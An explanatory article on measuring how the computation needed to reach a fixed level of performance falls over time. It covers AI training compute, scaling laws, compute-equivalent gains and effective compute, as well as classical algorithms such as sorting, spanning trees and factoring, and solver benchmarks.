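# Measuring the computation needed for a fixed task over time

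## What is held fixed and what is counted

The computation needed to carry out a fixed task tends to fall over time as people find better methods. For example, a simple way to sort a list of *n* items takes a number of steps that grows with *n*², while quicksort, which Tony Hoare described in 1962, takes on average a number that grows with *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against twenty million, on the same machine and with the same result. The computation needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) program to a given level of skill falls in a similar way. This affects how fast AI improves and who can build it. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, points out in a newsletter post that much smaller groups may later be able to afford an ability that only the largest developers can afford today.

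To measure how the computation needed for a task falls over time, a researcher chooses the task and a threshold level of performance on it, then finds C(t), the smallest number of operations that any method known at date t needs to reach that threshold. The rate of compute reduction is C(t) divided by C(t + 1), with t in years. A rate of 2 means that the computation needed halves every year, and a rate of 1 means no progress. C(t) can never rise, because old methods remain available.

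Most AI researchers instead report higher scores and pay little attention to the computation needed to reach them. But equal gains in score can represent very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give the example of accuracy rising from 94.99% to 99.99%, which is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first makes errors about 500 times rarer, while the second does not even halve them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. Holding performance fixed and counting operations gives a scale that does have equal steps, although how much a given performance threshold matters is still a question of judgement.

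### Counting operations

For a fixed task, compute means the total number of operations performed, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single operation, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people also use "compute" to mean the chips or their speed in operations per second. A chip that runs twice as fast finishes a job in half the time but performs the same number of operations.

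Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of operations for one example, multiplied by the number of examples in a full pass over the data and the number of passes. A better method can lower any of these, either by using fewer operations per example or by learning as much from fewer examples. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 2.7 × 10^17 operations to train. Most of the Claude models that the developer Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A model near that limit would have used several hundred million times as many operations as AlexNet.

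Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. The amount needed for a fixed task declines at its own rate. OpenAI, an AI developer, reported in a 2020 summary that a later network, ShuffleNet, matched AlexNet's accuracy after five years with one-eighteenth of the inference compute. Training and inference compute can also partly substitute for each other. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more inference compute and do better on hard problems, so a count of training compute alone can leave out part of the compute needed for a result.

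Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then refines the model for use, with methods including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Training the student this way can take very little compute, but that figure excludes the compute already used to produce the teacher.

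### Stating the threshold

The most direct way to set a threshold is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, a threshold might be 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the right label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. Benchmarks are concrete, but they become less useful as AI improves. Hernandez and Brown report that AI took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a test of language understanding. A benchmark that researchers abandon as quickly as GLUE can support only a short record of falling compute.

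Pretraining loss is available for much longer. It is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not see in training. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (2 in this example). Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put the loss on OpenAI's internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The same models would have different losses on newspaper articles, so a loss is hard to interpret without knowing what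 text it was measured on.

Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. To capture such gains, researchers can use a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to combine them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Models with similar losses can have very different scores. IT之家 reports a loss of about 0.904 for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index.

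Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, so *Over eight months of progress in two* cautions that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Lewis's complaint about unequal steps also applies to any such index, but it matters less here because using a threshold only requires determining reliably whether a model is above or below it.

### The scaling law

More training compute generally brings lower loss, and the relation is regular enough to write as a formula. Hernandez and Brown cite work from 2020 by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, who found that the loss of language models follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude. A common form of such a scaling law is

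L = E + A × C^(−b).

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never wholly predictable. The constant A sets how far above the floor a method's loss is at a given compute, and the exponent b sets how quickly extra compute shrinks that gap. Nobody knows the true floor. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not expect a loss of zero to be possible, but does not know how inherently unpredictable its data are.

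In an invented example where b is 0.1, using ten times as much compute shrinks the gap above the floor by about a fifth, and halving the gap takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much. If the floor is 0.5, lowering the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.4 and takes about 9 times as much compute. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 and takes 1,024 times as much. Both steps lower the loss by 0.1, so a difference in loss is a poor guide to a difference in compute unless one knows where on the curve it lies. The result also depends on the floor. If the floor were zero and the exponent still 0.1, going from 1.0 to 0.9 would take only about 2.9 times as much compute.

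A better method moves the curve. Solving the formula for compute gives

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/b),

so that with b at 0.1, a method that lowers A by 10% reaches any given loss with about 2.9 times less compute. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the whole curve shifts to the left. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company might read off the saving, again with made-up figures. It trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, then extends the curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The newer methods have saved a factor of about 3, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain.

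An improvement can also change the exponent. The old and new curves are then no longer parallel, and no single factor describes the saving because it depends on how much compute the developer uses. If the new method has a larger exponent b and the same floor, the saving grows with scale.

### Methods, hardware and money

The dollar cost of reaching a threshold is the number of operations needed multiplied by the price of each. Better methods reduce the number of operations, and better hardware reduces their price. Spending more money lets a developer buy more operations and so reach a higher threshold, but it doesn't change the price of an operation or the number needed for a given threshold.

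Hernandez and Brown separate these quantities, which people often merge because all of them contribute to more capable AI. They found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so the same result became nearly 500 times cheaper if buyers received the full benefit of both, but only the factor of 44 is compute reduction. Increased spending is separate from both gains. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8 over those six years, so much of the growth came from larger budgets and more chips per run.

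Dollar prices can fall much faster than operation counts. In DawnBench, a contest to train models quickly and cheaply, entrants cut the cost of reaching a certain ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year of the contest's announcement. The operations needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold between 2015 and 2019. Entrants benefited from better methods, newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and code that used more of each chip's capacity, and the dollar figure does not separate these contributions.

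### Converting between rates

Researchers express the same fall as a total factor, a yearly factor or a halving time. If compute falls by a factor F over T years, the yearly factor is

r = F^(1/T),

and the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln r. For the AlexNet result, 44^(1/7) is about 1.7, and the halving time comes to a little over 15 months; Hernandez and Brown give 16. They call it the doubling time of efficiency, which is the same quantity, since needing half the compute is the same as being twice as efficient. In the other direction, a halving time of 8 months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8.

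| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15 to 16 months | 5-fold |
| 2 | 12 months | 8-fold |
| 2.8 | 8 months | 23-fold |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 60 | 2 months | 216,000-fold |

Small differences in the yearly factor compound into very large ones over time. Converting a fall measured over a short period to a yearly factor also magnifies noise. A fivefold fall in one month converts to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year, and Epoch AI's newsletter mentions an estimate of exactly that size as an obvious outlier. A yearly factor based on a few weeks or months of data is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed the fall continue for a year.

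### The choices behind every rate

Before doing any of this arithmetic, a researcher has to choose a task and its test data, then a performance threshold. The threshold has to be a level that someone has already reached, because until then there is no compute figure to start from. This leaves out a kind of progress that may matter more. OpenAI's 2020 summary notes that the first system with a new ability may have reduced the computation needed from an infeasible amount to a merely high one, and a rate that starts from that system does not include that reduction.

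The researcher must also decide which compute to count. A figure for the final training run omits earlier runs that failed or tested different settings. A figure for pretraining omits post-training, and a figure for a distilled model omits the compute used to train its teacher.

The last choice is which models or methods to compare. A study of released models needs each model's training compute, capability and release date. Missing compute figures shrink the sample, and a few unusual models can then dominate the result. In a comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one reader objected that the high rate came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader said their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a record starts from such a model, the next one to match it will seem to need remarkably little compute, even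 if another developer already had methods that were nearly as good. The reader granted that this drop in compute is real, but held that it differs from progress among the most efficient methods, which earlier studies had usually tried to estimate.

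## How compute reduction relates to other measures of progress

The rate of compute reduction is how quickly the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. People also describe progress in AI by fixing the compute, the budget or only the date, and each approach measures something different.

| Measure | Question it answers | What can change it besides better methods |
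|---|---|---|
| Compute at fixed performance | How many operations does a known result take now? | Better training data |
| Performance at fixed compute | How good a result does a given number of operations buy now? | Better training data |
| Best performance by date | What can the best existing system do? | Bigger budgets, cheaper chips, more data |
| Data at fixed performance | How many examples does a known result take now? | More compute spent on each example |
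| Price at fixed performance | What does a known result cost now? | Cheaper chips, or fuller use of them |

When a better method shifts the curve of performance against compute, the horizontal shift measures the compute saved at fixed performance, and the vertical shift measures the performance gained at fixed compute. These two measures can differ greatly in size. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.1, a gap above the floor only 10% smaller was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 2.9.

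A bigger budget can raise the best performance achieved by a given date without lowering the compute needed for older results. Distillation can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does not let anyone reach higher ones with the same 10^25 operations.

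### Data and price

The compute needed for a result can fall while the data needed rises. According to figures from Hernandez and Brown, ShuffleNet needed more than twice as many passes over the training images as MobileNet, an earlier network, to match AlexNet's accuracy. But each pass took only about a quarter of the operations, so the total compute fell by almost half.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used more compute to reduce the amount of text needed for training. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, so they studied how to train a language model when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They trained larger models on the same text repeatedly, limited memorisation, and combined the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, they project that this recipe reaches a loss for which their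 baseline would need 5.17 times as much text. The extra passes and models require more computation, so the method would count as a step backwards if progress were measured by compute alone.

Better methods can reduce the compute or the data needed for a task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the two savings separately for image recognition. They found that better methods had mostly reduced the need for compute. The estimated effect on the need for data was smaller, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

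Price also depends on hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This drop reflects both cheaper operations and better methods.

A price can also fall while the number of operations stays the same or even rises. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one step inside a language model, saves time and energy without changing the operation count. Chips also run some operations much faster than others, such as large matrix multiplications, which they can split into parts and do at once, and arithmetic on numbers with fewer digits. A design built around such operations can need more of them than an older design and still cost less to train. Conversely, a shortage of chips could raise the price of a result even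 as the compute needed for it fell. The price customers pay to use a finished model is separate and depends on inference compute.

### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements measured on different scales. The paper studies techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. If one technique raises accuracy on a mathematics test by 10% and another lowers perplexity by 10%, it isn't obvious which is the bigger advance, so the paper converts both improvements into training compute. For a model trained with compute C that uses the technique, C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the technique would need to get the same score. The gain is C′/C. This definition assumes that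 both models use their training compute as well as possible, since a badly trained baseline would inflate the result.

They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they relied on often gave only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small language model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests from using tools was more than 20.

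A gain measured on one test may not carry over to another. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, the gain was over 3,900 on following instructions and over 130 on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many others. The measure also leaves out inference compute. Using a second model to choose the best of 100 candidate answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

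*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from a single number to a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method performs as well with compute C / f(C). For example, if f(10^20) is 5, the new method needs 2 × 10^19 operations to match the old one at 10^20. Here C is the compute of the old method, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the compute of the improved model. This choice makes no difference only if the gain is the same at every scale.

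### Curves with the same slope and with different slopes

Suppose that two methods have the same floor and the same exponent b, and differ only in the constant A. The new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old one with compute C when

A_new × (C / f(C))^(−b) = A_old × C^(−b).

Both sides contain C^(−b), which cancels, leaving

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/b).

The gain doesn't depend on C. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the two curves are parallel lines, so one experiment at a convenient size would be enough to find the gain at every other size.

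Now suppose that the constant is the same for both methods but the exponents differ, so that the old method's loss is A × C^(−0.05) above the floor and the new method's is A × C^(−0.06). The two methods match when

(C / f(C))^0.06 = C^0.05.

The new method therefore needs C^(5/6) operations to match the old one's C, and f(C) = C^(1/6). No single factor describes the improvement:

| Operations used by the old method | Operations the new method needs to match it | Gain |
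|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^10 | 100 |
| 10^18 | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^20 | 10,000 |

Researchers call this a scale-dependent gain. Its size is very sensitive to the exponents. If the new exponent were 0.055 instead of 0.06, the gain at 10^24 would be about 150 instead of 10,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that one test is enough to find a constant gain, but a scale-dependent gain has to be tested at many scales. Gundlach and colleagues have measured differences in slope between two language model designs.

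A method with a better slope can also perform worse at low compute. If the new method's constant A were about 51% higher than the old one's, the gain would be C^(1/6) / 1,000, and the methods would break even at 10^18 operations. The new method would need a tenth of the compute to match an old run of 10^24 operations, but ten times the compute to match an old run of 10^12. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to classical algorithms, where a procedure whose running time grows with *N* can be slower than one whose running time grows with *N*² until *N* is large enough to outweigh the first procedure's higher overhead. They cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature version of a modern vision network only as much compute as a network from 1989 had used, and found that the modern design did not perform well.

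When curves cross like this, a researcher sees no progress when testing at a low threshold but a lot at a high one.

### Matching old results and matching new ones

In a 2024 note, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho distinguished two ways to measure progress from 2020 to 2024. One could measure how much less compute the 2024 methods need to match the results of 2020, or how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the results of 2024. Ho observed that people often treat the two as the same number, and left open which is larger because there was little reliable experimental evidence.

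When the curves are parallel, the factor by which the new method reduces the computation needed to match the old run equals the factor by which the old method increases the computation needed to match the new run. The two factors differ in the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. Suppose the old developers trained with 10^18 operations and the new developers with 10^20. The new method matches the old run with 10^15 operations, 1,000 times fewer. The old method needs 10^24 operations to match the new run, 10,000 times more.

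The answers differ because they hold different levels of performance fixed. The new run's loss is only half as far above the floor as the old run's, and the new method saves more compute at that harder threshold. At any one threshold, the compute ratio between the two methods is the same whichever one is scaled up or down. The difference between the answers doesn't depend on the new developers having a larger budget. If they had also used 10^18 operations, the old method would have needed about 4,000 times as much compute to match their result, which is still four times the factor saved by using the new method to match the old result. If the new method's advantage shrank with scale, matching the new result would give the smaller factor.

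*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposed two ways to compare chess programs from different periods. The first is to find how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one on the old one's original hardware. The second is to find how much compute the old program needs to compete with the new one on modern hardware. As an illustration, Christiano imagined answers of 1% of the old hardware's compute and 10,000 times the modern hardware's. Programmers design for the computers they have, so a modern program is partly better and partly just better suited to large amounts of compute. In Christiano's view, the comparison on old hardware isolates the general improvement, while the one on modern hardware also includes the adaptation to more compute. He added that the old-hardware figure understates progress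 if people have stopped trying to write good programs for slow machines.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the blogger Hippke had already run a recent version of the chess program Stockfish with less and less compute. Its advantage over older programs was worth at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, and it narrowed on the slowest machines, where no program can do very much. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the opposite direction, giving an older version more compute, and found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times more compute to match the 2021 version. These figures come from different pairs of programs, so they do not show how much the two directions differ for any one pair.

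### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute a reference method would have needed to do as well as a given training run. It equals the run's actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over the reference method. In the example, the new run used 10^20 operations and has an effective compute of 10^24 operations, with the old method as the reference.

Effective compute is a useful measure because it combines larger training runs and better methods in one number. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain from better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to compare OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train, and methods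 improved threefold a year for four years, a gain of about 80-fold, so effective compute grew about 800,000-fold.

These products are correct only if the curves are parallel. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they match those of 2018, but their factor of 25 comes from the opposite comparison, in which newer networks match AlexNet with less compute. If the newer methods also have better slopes, the factor under their definition is larger. In the worked example, the same substitution would mean multiplying 10^20 by the gain of 1,000 found at the old threshold, which gives 10^23, a tenth of the right answer. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and think 25 is probably too low, mainly because it leaves out the methods that made new abilities possible.

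The measured gain also depends on the reference method. Suppose developers keep using the new method from the example unchanged and train with ten times more compute each year. Their gain over the old method grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, every year, while their gain relative to the new method is always 1. Comparing with the old method therefore gives a steady rate of progress, even though nobody has invented anything.

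Gundlach and colleagues show how this could happen with language models. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers (the design behind current language models) that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The second result assumes that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale, which Forethought disputes. But whenever slopes differ, fast progress relative to an old method doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current ones.

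Effective compute is still convenient for forecasting because it combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs in a single measure. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses it this way but calls it a simplification that neglects many important features of progress in methods.

### When no finite factor exists

Sometimes no amount of compute would let the old method match the new result. Suppose that two methods have the same A and an exponent of 0.1, but the old one's loss can only approach 0.5, while the new one's can approach 0.4. To reach a loss of 0.6, the old method needs 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute as the new one. To reach 0.51, the old method needs 11^10, or about 26 billion, times as much. It never reaches 0.5, so there is no compute-equivalent gain to report at or below that threshold, and Gundlach and colleagues treat f as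 undefined there.

A loss floor that comes only from the unpredictability of the text should be the same for every method, but methods can also stop improving for other reasons, such as a shortage of data. Kim and colleagues project that their method, with 200 million tokens, would reach a loss that the baseline could reach only with 5.17 times as much text. Extra compute could not get the baseline to that loss on the same text, so the compute reduction has no finite value.

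Estimated rates can become extreme well before this point. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach different levels of ImageNet accuracy had fallen. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%, which was close to the best results of the time. These are equivalent to yearly reductions by factors of about 3, 5 and 250,000. The last figure is so large mainly because early methods might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach 88%, so it doesn't represent the rate of progress in image recognition in general.

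A compute reduction factor may also exist but be too large to measure. Hippke played 1,000 games between Stockfish and Rebel 6, a chess program from the 1990s, on the same modern computer, and Rebel lost every game. The result shows that Rebel is much weaker, but not how much weaker or how much more compute it would need to match Stockfish.

One solution is to choose a threshold that both methods reach, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they tested individual components of a language model. This always gives a number, but it excludes whatever only the new method can do. When a single ratio would be astronomically large, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Comparing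 AlphaGo with even earlier programs, which would have tried every possible move, gives a far larger number with little practical meaning.

### The access effect and the performance effect

A better method lets people with little compute reach results that used to be out of their range, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets people with a lot of compute reach results that nobody has reached before, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for methods that learn from less data. The access effect is the sideways shift of the curve, and the performance effect is the upward shift. Pilz and colleagues put money on the horizontal axis, so cheaper chips contribute to both effects.

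In one thought experiment, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet afford to train a model with a particular ability. As costs fall, the large developer can afford it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to something better. A fast rate of compute reduction can therefore spread an ability to smaller groups, but it does not by itself mean that they are catching up with the best systems.

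If a follower has *k* times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of *r* each year, the follower can do the task log k / log r years after the leader. A group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would be about 6.3 years behind if the requirement fell threefold a year, and three years behind if it fell tenfold. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to be the first to develop most dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The delay gives those developers and governments a limited time to prepare defences before others can train similar models.

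The calculation assumes that the requirement falls at the same rate at every scale. A method whose savings grow with scale helps the largest developers most. In the worked example, it cuts the requirement by a factor of 10,000 for a developer who had been using 10^24 operations, but by only 1,000 for one who had been using 10^18. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, past progress in language models has favoured developers with more compute. Leaders can also extend their advantage by raising their budgets faster than others, or by keeping their methods secret so that only their own requirement falls. OpenAI published details of the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

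The performance effect weakens when a task has a limit on how well it can be done. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better methods could barely raise the leaders' accuracy, but they could still reduce the compute everyone else needed to match it. Followers catch up in such cases. They can also get an ability without training for it if the developer of a leading model publishes its weights.

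## Classical algorithms and solvers, where the task can be stated exactly

Some tasks, such as sorting a list or factoring a number into two primes, have results that are either right or wrong. They need no threshold score, because anyone can check that an old method and a new one have done the same job. This makes them the clearest cases of "the same task" in computing, and some have records that go back more than half a century. How much compute a new method saves still depends on the size of the problem and on which examples of it a researcher tests.

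### Problem size

Replacing the simple sorting method with quicksort cuts the number of steps by a factor of about n / log₂ n, which grows with the length of the list:

| Items | Simple method | Quicksort | Saving | Yearly factor if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | 100 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million | 5.7 |

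The ten-year period is arbitrary, but over that period the same invention gives a halving time of 18 months for short lists and less than five months for the longest ones, so the result depends heavily on the size chosen. The same difficulty arises with neural networks when gains depend on scale.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, calculated such savings for a wide range of problems. They used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each consisting of the algorithms proposed for one problem. They took the formula for how each algorithm's worst-case number of steps grows with problem size, and used these formulas to calculate how quickly the number of steps had fallen for a given problem size.

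About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved enormously, typically because someone replaced an algorithm whose steps grow exponentially with one whose steps grow as a power of n. Going from 2^n steps to n³, for example, saves a factor of about 10^24 when n is 100. For the families in between, improvement depended heavily on problem size. The share of all families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% with n at 1,000, 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those three sizes, well short of halving the computation every year. Thompson told MIT, in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, that better algorithms become substantially more important than better hardware as problems reach billions or trillions of data points.

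A family had about eight algorithms on average, and only a few of them reduced the number of steps. The compute needed for a typical textbook problem therefore stays flat for years and then drops suddenly, and a yearly rate averages these drops over long periods without improvement. The sample probably overstates progress somewhat, since a problem is more likely to get into a textbook if people have found clever ways to solve it.

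### When a better bound saves no compute

These formulas leave out constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 5n steps and one that takes 500n both count as "linear". The formulas also describe the hardest possible input, which may be nothing like the inputs people have. A large improvement in theory can therefore leave the compute needed in practice unchanged.

Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of running a factory, when the costs and limits are all linear. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 usually solves such problems quickly, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples on which its number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method avoids this exponential growth on every linear program. This was a major advance in the worst case, but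 the ellipsoid method was much slower than simplex on real problems, and people kept using simplex.

The minimum spanning tree problem is an even clearer example. The task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm from 2000 does this in a number of steps proportional to m × α(m, n), where m is the number of links, n is the number of points, and α is a function that grows extremely slowly. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by removing the α, which gave the first deterministic algorithm that provably takes a number of steps proportional to m. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes their statement that an AI model generated the main ideas.

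But α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, as Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* Removing it can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of 4, and only if the constants stay the same. Suppose, with invented constants, that the old algorithm takes 10 × α steps per link and the new one takes 50. For a network with a billion links, the old one needs at most 40 billion steps and the new one needs 50 billion. The new algorithm would take fewer steps only if α were above 5, which would require a network too large to exist.

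Lecture notes by Salavatipour and Yu (2025), *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences*, describe an earlier algorithm by David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. According to the problem page *Minimum Spanning Tree*, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm in 2002 that is as fast as any deterministic one can be, up to a constant factor, though nobody knew exactly how fast that was. The new proof that a deterministic linear-time algorithm exists therefore shows that their 24-year-old algorithm also takes linear time.

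Factoring, the task of finding the primes that multiply to give a number N, had a similar advance in the same month. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's AI system Cogentic improved a bound on the expected time for factoring that had stood since 1992. Mathematicians write such bounds as

L[a, c] = e^(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a)),

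leaving out smaller terms. The old bound was L[1/2, 1] and the new one is L[1/3, 105]. The smaller value of a makes the new bound grow more slowly, but the constant of 105 is very large. For a number of 617 digits, the size that protects much of the web, the old formula gives about 10^44 steps and the new one gives about 10^1,900. That is far more than it would take to try every possible factor in turn. The new formula gives the smaller figure only for numbers of more than about 18 trillion digits.

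In practice people use the general number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. Mathematicians expected it to take about L[1/3, 1.92] steps but could not prove it. Cogentic's result therefore brings the proven running time closer to what they already expected of existing methods, and does not reduce the work of factoring any number of practical interest.

Researchers sometimes know from the start that a method whose step count grows faster with problem size is still the better one to use. An Anthropic statement that thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* describes a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems that some newer encryption depends on. The algorithm needs fewer steps than earlier methods for very large keys, but is dramatically slower for keys of the size people use.

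### Solvers and the problems they are tested on

Instead of comparing formulas, researchers can run the programs. A famous figure for linear programming comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* cites as an example of the bold claims made about algorithms. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The algorithmic improvement averaged a factor of 2.0 a year over the 15 years, so the compute needed for this problem halved about every 12 months. However, this is only one problem, and it was chosen because it showed how much algorithms can matter.

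Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered more systematic evidence from competition results, benchmark studies and records in factoring, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming, SAT solvers, machine learning, and programs that play chess or Go. Grace tried to separate the contributions of software and hardware. The data were noisy, but in general the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If these gains are compared on a logarithmic scale and hardware doubles in speed every two years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. Progress was also fairly smooth from year to year, without the sudden drops in compute seen in Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families. One likely reason is that many small changes can improve a working solver without changing its worst-case formula.

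Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Some of its solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. But AI Impacts, a research group that summarises Grace's findings, points out that mixed-integer programming had drawn attention because its performance had improved so much. Other optimisation problems had a less consistent record. Choosing a domain after seeing its results makes progress look faster than it would in a domain chosen beforehand.

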